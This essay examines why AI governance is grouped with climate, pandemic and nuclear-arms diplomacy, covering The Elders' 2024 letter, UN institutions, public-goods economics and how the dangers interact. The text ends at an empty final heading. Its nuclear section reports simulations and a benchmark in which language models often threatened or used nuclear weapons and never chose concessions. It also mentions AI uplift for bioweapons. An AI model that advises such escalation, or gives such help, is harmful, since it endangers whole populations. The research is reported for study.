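# Why AI Governance Is Linked with Fossil Fuels, Pandemics and Nuclear Arms as One Multilateral Agenda

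## What the joint agenda asks for and what "linking" can mean

AI governance means the laws, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Some political leaders and campaigners group AI with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and ask governments to act on all four through international cooperation.

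The Elders and the Future of Life Institute set out this joint agenda in an open letter of 15 February 2024. The Elders is a group of former heads of state and senior officials founded by Nelson Mandela. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit best known for its work on AI. Eleven months earlier, it had published a letter calling on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

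In the letter that The Elders (2024) published, the signatories ask governments to agree how to pay for a transition to clean energy, restart arms control talks to lower the risk of nuclear war, conclude an "equitable" pandemic treaty, and begin to build the global governance that would make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk". The letter does not use the words "fossil fuels", which come from press coverage. Duncan's *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* reported the first request that same day as one for financing the transition away from fossil fuels. The two versions are close but not identical, since a government can finance clean energy while continuing to extract fossil fuels.

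The signatories call the dangers "existential threats". An existential threat is strictly one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but campaigners often use the phrase for anything that endangers people everywhere. The letter leans towards this looser use, since its signatories write that "some" of the threats put life on earth at risk. For three of the threats, they point to harm or danger that people can already see: a changing climate, a pandemic that killed millions, and wars in which people now talk openly of using nuclear weapons. They are much more tentative about AI. They "do not yet know how significant" its risks will be, so they include it because of the harm it might do.

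The signatories argue that humanity has the knowledge and resources to deal with these problems, but that too many leaders lack the will or ability to act and reach for short-term fixes. They call for "long-view leadership" and give five tests of it. A leader should think past the next election and deliver for future generations as well as living ones; accept that lasting answers take compromise; show compassion for all people, as equals in dignity and rights; uphold the international rule of law, with the openness and accountability that durable agreements need; and offer hope in a shared future instead of appealing to a divided past. None of the tests mentions nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI, and all five could apply equally well to an issue like pensions. This suggests that the signatories see one failure of leadership behind several very different problems.

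The signatories also had that year's events in mind. Half of the world's adults faced elections in 2024, and the letter came out shortly before the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of ministers, military leaders and diplomats. The signatories saw the Summit of the Future, a meeting of UN members in New York that September, as the moment "to change direction".

Duncan counted more than 130 public figures among the signatories on the first day. The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* puts the final number at over 150, from nearly 60 countries. Members of the public could also sign, and Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* had 2,672 signatures in total by September 2026. That is far fewer than the 31,810 on the institute's earlier letter about pausing AI, though website signature counts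 reflect publicity at least as much as agreement.

The list included specialists in each of the four dangers. Christiana Figueres had led the UN's climate work, and Mohamed ElBaradei had run the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Joy Phumaphi co-chaired a board that monitors the world's readiness for pandemics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, for research on AI. The list also included celebrities and a grandson of J. Robert Oppenheimer. The presidents and prime ministers whom The Elders name had all left office, so the people making the requests could not carry them out themselves.

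### Where governments deal with each danger

Many of the signatories' aims are what economists call global public goods, benefits such as a stable climate that every country enjoys whether or not it contributes. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the effort to others. Governments can try to overcome this through a multilateral process, which is open to all or most states and usually runs through the United Nations or a treaty body, or through a minilateral one, which includes only the few states that matter most to the problem. In an example of minilateral diplomacy, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they also announced plans in the same statement to produce more petroleum. A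 small group can evidently assemble its own package of issues, which need not resemble The Elders' package.

The request about clean energy falls mainly under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and later built on with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Its members, nearly every country in the world, meet once a year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The COP decides by consensus because its members never agreed on a voting rule. According to Depledge (2024), *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, the draft rules of procedure prepared before the first COP in 1995 included rule 42, which allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by lobbyists in the United States, opposed any such vote. Donor countries also wanted consensus on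 financial decisions, because the recipients could always outvote them. At every session, the parties still apply all the draft rules except rule 42, as the official guide for chairs explains (UNFCCC, 2017).

Consensus in the UN usually means that nobody states an objection, so a country that dislikes a decision can let it pass by staying silent. It is less clear whether one country can block a decision when the 197 others don't object, because the climate convention's members have never defined consensus. At the 2010 COP in Cancún, the president, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia with the words "consensus does not mean unanimity", but at other meetings a handful of objections has been enough to stop a text. The parties can, however, adopt amendments to the climate treaties by a three-quarters vote. The convention's reliance on consensus is unusual, according to Grist, an environmental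 news outlet, because most UN bodies, including the General Assembly, allow voting in at least some circumstances.

The pandemic treaty was still under negotiation when the letter appeared. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, began the talks in 2021 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 at the World Health Assembly, where every member has a seat and decisions can be put to a vote. Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted* records 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions in committee, followed by consensus in the full Assembly the next day. Adoption did not make the agreement binding. Before states can sign it, they must agree on an annex about pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), a system for rapidly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, as well as the resulting benefits, such as vaccines.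 The agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, as WHO explains. The parties will then have a COP of their own, with one vote per country. Under the treaty text, WHO (2025), they must try for consensus on amendments but may fall back on a three-quarters majority, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. The text also denies WHO's staff any authority to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, or to prescribe national law.

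The signatories did not specify which arms control talks they wanted governments to relaunch. One candidate is the treaty talks between the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals. The two presidents signed the most recent treaty, New START, in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads, according to Sobhan (2026) in *New START*. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year for checking compliance. Such treaties are made by agreement between the two governments rather than by a vote. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that there has been no treaty since New START expired in February 2026.

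Multilateral nuclear diplomacy rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Its parties have agreed that no more countries may acquire nuclear weapons, that existing arsenals should be eliminated, and that everyone may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Diplomats call this exchange between countries with and without nuclear weapons a "grand bargain". University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* notes that only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. The members hold a review conference every five years. The draft rules for the 2026 conference, reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allow a vote once delegates have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The president then defers the vote for 48 hours to allow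 one more attempt, after which a two-thirds majority decides. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, observes that in practice delegates stick to consensus, which gives every state something close to a veto. A single determined government can therefore obstruct the nuclear negotiations in much the same way as the climate negotiations, which have no voting rule.

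Of the four issues, AI had the least developed international institutions. The signatories asked governments only to "start to build" AI governance, and UN members had not yet created the two bodies that now deal with it. They agreed to create them at the Summit of the Future and settled the details in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The first body is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others meet for up to two days a year.

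Neither body can make rules, and both must exclude military AI from their work. That exclusion covers AI systems in nuclear command posts, which combine two of the dangers the signatories name. The closest thing to a collective decision will come around the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are responsible for getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

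### Three meanings of "linking"

People who want to link AI with these other dangers may mean quite different things by "linking". The mildest form is linking in advocacy, which means naming several dangers in one appeal without proposing to negotiate them together. The 2024 letter is an example.

Linking in institutions goes further by giving one body, summit or set of rules responsibility for several dangers. At the Summit of the Future, for example, UN members adopted a single pact that dealt with climate change and nuclear weapons and had an annex on digital technology, including AI.

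In bargaining, linking issues (or "issue linkage") means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. Vladimir Putin did this after Russia suspended parts of New START in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would not resume inspections and data exchanges unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms talks. China's government did something similar when it declined to continue nuclear talks with Washington after November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

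Both of these are refusals, but issue linkage can also produce agreement when each side gives way on the issue it cares less about. The PABS annex is an attempt to do this within a single treaty by trading access to pathogens for access to vaccines. In a package deal, states must accept or reject several issues as a whole.

These meanings are easy to confuse, but an argument for the first is not enough to justify the others. Someone can sign an appeal about all four dangers and still strongly oppose making a limit on warheads depend on a climate fund.

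The letter links the four issues only through advocacy. Its signatories ask for four separate actions, which differ because the negotiations were at different stages: agree on finance, relaunch arms talks, conclude a treaty, and start to build governance. They do not propose a single treaty or suggest that progress on one request should wait for progress on another. They come closest to institutional linking when they mention the Summit of the Future, but they do not ask the governments meeting there to take charge of all four subjects.

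People disagree about how far to link these issues. Some want governments to link them more firmly, through common institutions or bargaining. Others would keep the negotiations separate so that a dispute in one does not spread to the rest. Some think AI is moving too fast to wait for the other issues and should come first, or be grouped with fewer of them. Some governments and critics reject the agenda altogether because they see it as a threat to national sovereignty or doubt that these dangers belong on one list.

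## The case from shared causes: short-term politics and dangers no state can stop alone

Climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI would harm people in very different ways, but one argument for putting them on a single agenda is that governments neglect all four because of the same political failings. The Elders wrote in their *Strategy 2023-2027* (2023) that "nations lack the ability or will to manage these risks". The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar complaint about humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. He argues that technology has given people the power to destroy themselves while their wisdom has hardly grown, and that they lack "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which they could never recover.

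Neither statement explains why governments would fail in this way. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, offers an explanation in *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture he gave in Tasmania that May. Most of his examples concern AI and engineered pandemics, but he thinks the same problems have complicated climate and nuclear negotiations.

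### Why governments pay too little for protection

Preventing a disaster costs money now, while the benefits come later and may go unnoticed. If tighter laboratory rules prevent an outbreak, for example, nobody will know that it would have happened. The political scientist Daniel Drezner writes that leaders can be rewarded for responding to a crisis but find it almost impossible to claim credit for preventing one, because voters rarely ask what would have happened otherwise. Leigh gives the example of COVID-19, when many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and tests in early 2020 even though SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all shown that new diseases could spread quickly.

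Governments also struggle to know how much to spend on protection. Leigh notes that the chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300 a year, a figure that helps insurers set premiums and governments decide how many firefighters they need. There are no comparable records for human extinction, so officials depend on sparse evidence and expert judgement, and may underestimate the risk.

Even a government that knew the odds and could wait for the benefits would face a second problem, because most of the benefits go to other countries. Suppose a measure costs a government 10 and is worth 100 to the world. If the country receives 5% of the benefit, its government would spend 10 to gain 5. It declines, and the world misses out on a net gain of 90.

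If twenty identical states each carry out a measure like this, each pays 10 and receives 5 from each of the twenty measures, or 100 in total, for a net gain of 90. But any one of them would do better by dropping out, because it would save 10 and lose only the 5 from its own measure, for a net gain of 95. Since every government can work this out, they may all do nothing, although each would much prefer that everyone act. Economists call this free-riding. States can overcome it by agreeing that each will contribute only if the others do, provided they can check on one another.

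The third problem is that many of the people who would benefit have not been born. As Leigh points out, they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their interests count only as much as living people choose. He credits Ord with observing that protecting humanity combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of making policy across generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk is a global public good, and that one could make a moral case for ranking it above all others.

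Counting future people can change this calculation a great deal. Suppose the same measure is also worth 900 to people living fifty years from now. The world's total benefit is then 1,000, but a government that considers only today's voters still counts a gain of 5. If it cared as much about its own future citizens as its present ones, it would add 5% of 900, or 45, and would pay 10 to gain 50 even if it cared nothing for foreigners.

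Economists, however, usually value a benefit less the later it comes, typically by 3% to 5% a year. At 3%, the 45 shrinks to about 10, and the government still pays because its total gain of 15 exceeds the cost. At 5%, the 45 shrinks to about 4 and the government refuses. Leigh thinks such rates make sense for income streams but not for human lives. At 5% a year, he says, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

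Extinction is the extreme case, since it would remove every later benefit at once. Leigh expresses this with a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E is the expected value, or average over possible futures. S_t is 1 as long as humanity survives and 0 after that. A recession or a war lowers consumption for some years, but consumption can recover afterward. After extinction, S_t stays at 0, so later years add nothing to the total.

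Not everyone accepts that the lives missing from such a total are a loss. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Leigh finds this view hard to believe, but he also cites a calculation that does not depend on rejecting it. The economist Charles Jones estimated how much society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI, based on what people already pay to lower their own risk of death. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight, and in his baseline version the figure is above 8%.

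If Jones is even roughly right, people alive today have enough at stake to justify heavy spending for their own sake. The neglect therefore cannot be explained only by the fact that future generations have no vote. Much of it must be due to free-riding, short terms of office and the difficulty of seeing the danger.

### How The Elders added AI

The Elders reached their diagnosis before they added AI to their list of dangers. Their 2023 strategy set up programmes on three existential threats: climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It also had a programme on conflict, which they saw as both a threat in itself and a cause of other threats. The nuclear chapter listed AI, with hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities, among the technologies that leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

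In the same document, The Elders named a lack of political will as the main barrier to faster domestic climate policy. They wanted governments to treat pandemic preparedness as a global public good and fund it together, and they complained that nuclear weapons had a low priority on the international agenda. Tsakhia Elbegdorj, a member of the group and former president of Mongolia, helped launch the strategy in Washington at the unveiling of that year's Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to catastrophe. He titled his newsletter about it *On existential threats, political leaders are not doing enough* (2023).

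The open letter of February 2024 repeated some of the strategy's language almost word for word, with AI as a fourth danger. The signatories applied to AI an explanation that The Elders had written for the other three. That explanation may identify something general about politics, or it may be loose enough to fit almost any problem that governments have failed to solve.

The Elders were slower to change their own programme of work. When they reissued the strategy after Juan Manuel Santos replaced Mary Robinson as chair, they widened the climate programme to include nature but still had no programme on AI. They wrote in both editions that they achieve most with "focused objectives", which may be one reason for their caution.

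The Elders gave their fullest account of the causes in September 2025, in *Global cooperation in a fragmented world*, a policy paper on multilateralism. They blame the poor supply of global public goods on several things, including "short-sighted leadership", free-riding and the protectionism of wealthy states and their companies. They apply this explanation to climate change, pandemics and AI, and discuss nuclear weapons separately under global security.

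The Elders were much more alarmed about AI in their 2025 paper than the letter's signatories had been. They call AI an existential threat unless governments regulate it effectively, and cite predictions by Hinton and Bengio of a 10% to 20% chance that it will lead to human extinction. They blame profit-driven companies, competition between the United States and China, and leaders who put economic advantage ahead of managing the risks.

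On 21 September 2026, The Elders published principles on AI for political leaders. They accuse governments of failing in their responsibility to protect people from AI, and say that commercial and geopolitical competition is driving out cooperation. Their principle on cooperation begins, "No country can manage the risks of AI on its own." They want the United States and China to take the lead in starting negotiations on common safety standards. As evidence that governments can do such things, they cite the restriction of nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer. They write that all three were hard, but that "decisive leadership" made them possible.

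### Does a shared cause call for a shared remedy?

Short-term politics could be behind all four dangers without giving governments any reason to negotiate about them together. Similarly, smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but doctors do not treat the two with the same operation.

The three precedents in the AI principles point towards separate negotiations. Governments restricted nuclear weapons, banned chemical weapons and protected the ozone layer through different treaties, each with its own members and rules. Leaders then faced elections and were tempted to free-ride, much as leaders are now. They evidently overcame these problems one issue at a time, without first ending political short-termism.

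The Elders themselves often campaign on one issue at a time. Two weeks after the AI principles, one of their members, the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, published a newsletter on climate change, *The climate crisis will not wait for the world's geopolitics to improve*. She asks leaders to come to COP31, the 2026 climate conference in Turkey, with the courage to act. She praises France and Germany for publishing timetables for phasing out coal, oil and gas, and welcomes two new coalitions, one to phase out fossil fuels faster and one to expand the use of electricity.

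In November 2026 The Elders turned to an Ebola outbreak centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which by then had reached 10,000 reported cases. Their *Open letter to G20 leaders* calls the weak response "a failure of global political leadership". Donors had paid out only $1 billion of the $3 billion they had promised, and the group wanted governments to release the rest.

The Elders blamed political leaders on all three occasions but asked for quite different things. Only two governments can start the AI talks they want, while the climate newsletter is addressed to governments in general and the Ebola letter to the world's largest economies. Even in their joint campaign with the Future of Life Institute, the films made for The Elders' *Long-View Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024) share a single slogan but present different experts and solutions for each danger. The nuclear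 film promotes disarmament treaties, while the AI film calls for limits on AI systems, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves, and for developers to prove that their systems stay within those limits.

It is also unclear how far the causes are the same. Free-riding explains climate policy well, because most countries receive only a small share of the benefit from cutting their own emissions. It explains nuclear arms control less well, because the United States and Russia, which have some 11,000 nuclear weapons between them according to The Elders, would surely receive a large share of the benefit from avoiding a war with each other. In the example above, any state that received more than 10% of the benefit would pay for the measure by itself. A more likely obstacle is that neither government wants to limit its weapons unless it is confident that the other will too. Many leaders also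 believe that nuclear weapons keep their countries safe, a belief The Elders call a dangerous myth.

AI has some of the features of an arms race too. Leigh argues that companies and states gain profits or strategic advantage from more powerful systems, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to their rivals and to future generations. This leads to too much investment in dangerous capabilities and too little in protection. Climate change involves a similar incentive, since companies profit from fossil fuels, but the politics of the two industries differ. The Elders say that fossil fuel lobbies have encouraged hostility to global cooperation, while some AI companies are "crying out" for stronger governance of their own work.

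The Ebola outbreak doesn't fit the argument about short-termism well. If leaders win credit for responding to crises, as Drezner suggests, they should have sent money quickly once thousands of people were ill. The slow payments are easier to explain by national borders, since most of the patients were in central Africa, far from the donor countries' voters.

The four dangers have not risen and fallen together either. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was decreasing, thanks to progress on emissions and better evidence about how strongly the climate responds to them. He judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that the picture on pandemics was mixed, because COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also encouraged advances in vaccines. A common cause could still raise all four risks while other factors push each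 one up or down. But progress on one danger evidently does not require a general improvement in politics.

### Leadership as the common remedy

The Elders can accept most of this. Like the 2024 letter, their 2025 paper contains separate proposals for each danger, including majority voting at climate COPs, more money for WHO, and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first from the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They see leaders who take a long view as the remedy these dangers share.

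Ord's solution is similarly general. Besides managing today's risks, he wants humanity to become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". When he contributed an essay on existential risk to the UN's Human Development Report, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute quoted him as saying that there was already plenty of engagement with the UN on individual risks. He thought there was less on existential risk as a whole, including how to achieve lasting security from all such risks.

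The worked example shows why this might help. A government that gave its future citizens more weight would pay for the measure without a treaty or any promise from other states. It would presumably also do more about climate change, the next pandemic and the risks of AI, since the same change in outlook would affect every decision whose benefits lie far in the future. This is a good reason for linking the four dangers in advocacy, though not for issue linkage. Campaigners who want voters to reward far-sighted leaders can reasonably mention all four.

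Long-view leadership does less to reduce free-riding. Suppose a measure costs a country 10 and immediately produces benefits of 100, but 95 of that goes abroad. Even under a far-sighted government, the country would lose 5 by acting. The Elders' ideal leader would also feel compassion for all people, and so might count the 95. But that leader's voters would bear the cost and could elect somebody else.

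The Elders combine two explanations that are in tension. If leaders fail because they lack courage or wisdom, it makes sense to appeal to their consciences or replace them, but if they fail because of the incentives of their office, their successors will probably behave in much the same way. Several of The Elders faced those incentives in office. The claim that leadership is what's missing is also hard to test, since the main evidence for it is usually that governments haven't acted.

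The Elders propose some changes to the incentives. They support a UN special envoy who would speak for future generations, and similar posts in national governments. They are also interested in "global public investment", in which every country would pay into a common fund according to its means and have an equal say in how to spend it. When a few governments refuse to cooperate, they want the others to go ahead and let those governments join later. An envoy could speak about all four dangers together, but could not force any government to pay for anything.

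Finally, leaders can care about the distant future and still disagree about what to do. One might give up nuclear weapons to protect later generations, while another keeps them for the same reason, believing they prevent wars between great powers. Leigh describes a model by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster technological development can create new dangers but also produce more resources and better tools for protection. Depending on which effect is stronger, a leader who wanted humanity to survive might reasonably try to slow AI down or speed it up.

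## The case from interaction: how each danger can worsen the others

Another reason to group the four dangers is that each can make the others worse. A government could manage its nuclear weapons well and still face a higher risk of nuclear war because something had gone wrong with AI.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, described several such effects to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that putting AI into nuclear command systems would invite catastrophe and that AI could amplify risks in the life sciences. He added that the rush for minerals and data centres' use of energy and water were already inflaming tensions between countries. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants governments to act within that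 time.

### AI in nuclear command and warning

The best-known fear is that a computer will launch missiles on its own. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

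AI could also do harm even if humans make every decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer in his position might find it harder to doubt software that had nearly always been right. Software that drafts options for a president could also leave out the mildest one.

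The head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, has said that a human will always make the final decision but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems supporting that decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) cites his remarks and warns that relying too heavily on "black-box" systems could be dangerous even with a human in charge.

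No AI system is known to have advised a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers rely on simulations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three commercial language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

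Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Actual nuclear use was less common, but still very high by historical standards. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in between 64% and 86% of its games. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because of the simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

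One of Payne's results is relevant to The Elders' older worry that AI will leave leaders less time to decide. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

A larger test suggests that models are less aggressive when they advise on one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended a strike in more than 1.9% of its answers.

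The models' inconsistency is more worrying. When they were asked the same question five times, with the options shuffled each time, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, and neither tested software that a military uses. The behaviour may also be fairly easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical steps users can take to reduce escalation substantially. This is much less reassuring if armed forces adopt AI systems in a hurry, without testing them carefully first.

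AI might also make arms control harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if countries used such models. That conclusion goes too far, because New START's inspectors could have counted warheads even if an AI model had been advising the president. Enforcement would be harder for a future agreement about AI in command systems, because inspectors would have nothing as easy to count as warheads.

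When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, by Jensen and colleagues' count. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

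The Lima statement is one sentence about the final decision. It does not define human control or provide a way to check it. The nuclear powers have been much less willing to accept limits on the systems behind that decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those against. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

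Four of the governments that voted no had already promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. They are evidently willing to make a promise about who orders a launch, but not to accept a UN demand about the systems that inform that decision.

### AI and biological weapons

AI could make a pandemic more likely by helping someone create or release a dangerous pathogen. Biologists already use AI to predict protein structures, which helps them understand disease and design medicines, but some of the same knowledge could be misused. A general-purpose chatbot might also give a person with little training the kind of help that once required an expert.

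The evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons consists mostly of warnings and precautions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) warns that AI could help design pathogens against which people have no effective defence, but gives no example of anyone using it this way. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for one of its models because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

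AI might also help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no system to verify compliance. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump announced that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urges the convention's members to use this unexpected opportunity instead of dwelling on the proposal's details. Trump also said in the speech that he wanted countries to stop developing nuclear weapons (The Washington Times, 2025).

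The announcement was surprising because the United States had opposed verification machinery for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points this out and criticizes the proposal for having little substance. Verification is also difficult in practice because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Software might flag unusual purchases or research, but inspectors would still have to work out what the laboratory was for.

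This has little to do with the pandemic treaty that The Elders requested, because a different convention bans biological weapons. The treaty's unfinished annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) is relevant, though, because the more widely governments share the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, the more easily someone could use them to train an AI tool for harmful purposes.

### Data centres, a warmer climate and new diseases

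The link between AI and fossil fuels is easier to measure. Data centres need a lot of electricity day and night, and where a grid cannot supply enough clean power, utilities may build gas plants or keep old coal plants running. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. It expected their demand to roughly double by 2030, with renewables meeting nearly half of the increase and gas and coal together meeting more than 40%.

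This could be a serious problem for a region with many data centres, but its effect on the climate is modest. Even with that growth, the agency expected emissions from powering data centres to stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total in 2035. It also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy emissions by about 5%, though it saw no guarantee that companies would adopt them. So AI might help the climate more than it harms it. Whichever effect is larger, energy ministries can require cleaner power for data centres without settling how to make advanced AI safe.

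Climate change can in turn help diseases spread. As temperatures rise, animals move to cooler places, where they may exchange viruses with species they have never met before. Some of those viruses may later infect people. *Climate change increases cross-species viral transmission risk* (2022), by Colin Carlson and colleagues, modelled this process for 3,139 mammal species. It estimated that by 2070 viruses would pass between species about 4,000 times because of these new encounters, often in densely populated parts of Africa and Asia.

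A virus that passes from a bat to another mammal is still far from causing a pandemic, and the model cannot predict how many of these viruses would infect humans. The researchers also found that keeping warming below 2°C would not reduce viral sharing, because much of the species' movement happens early. They recommended looking for new viruses where species are moving. So even though climate change may cause outbreaks, cutting emissions could be a poor way to prevent them. Emissions cuts have many other benefits, but health agencies would still need to do the surveillance.

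### War and the loss of cooperation

War affects all four dangers at once because it makes governments less willing to cooperate. Perry World House identifies Russia's war in Ukraine as one of the main obstacles to extending New START, along with American concern about China's nuclear build-up. Political disputes short of war can do similar damage. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military dialogues.

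The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made the most general version of this argument in January 2026. Its experts blamed a "winner-takes-all great power competition" for undermining cooperation on nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. They also called the rise of nationalist autocracy a "threat accelerant", meaning that it makes these threats harder to reverse, though it is not an existential threat in itself.

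War and rivalry make agreement harder, but they have not stopped it everywhere. Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement while the war in Ukraine continued. China resumed the climate talks about three months after suspending them. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced their dialogue on nuclear risks when relations among them were poor.

### How much could an interaction add?

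A simple sum shows how an interaction can raise the total risk. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% in an ordinary year but 2% in a year with a serious AI incident, such as a failure in a warning system, and that there is a 10% chance of such an incident each year. All these numbers are invented. The yearly risk is:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.45% + 0.20% = 0.65%

If AI incidents had no effect on nuclear war, the risk would be 0.5%. The interaction adds 0.15 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the total. Specialists who work separately could easily overlook this increase. A nuclear analyst who ignored AI would report a risk of 0.5%, and an AI analyst who counted only the direct harm from AI systems would also leave out the 0.15 points.

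The same calculation can help compare policies. Halving the chance of an AI incident would reduce the total risk to 0.575%. Making command systems more robust, so that an incident raised the risk only to 1%, would reduce it to 0.55%. Halving the risk in ordinary years would reduce it to 0.425%, even if the risk in a year with an AI incident stayed at 2%. With these numbers, ordinary nuclear diplomacy reduces the risk most, even though the interaction is substantial.

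If an incident raised the risk to 10% instead of 2%, the total would be 1.45%, and halving the chance of AI incidents would lower it more than halving the ordinary risk. The right priority depends on how strong the interaction is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

### Attempts to judge the dangers together

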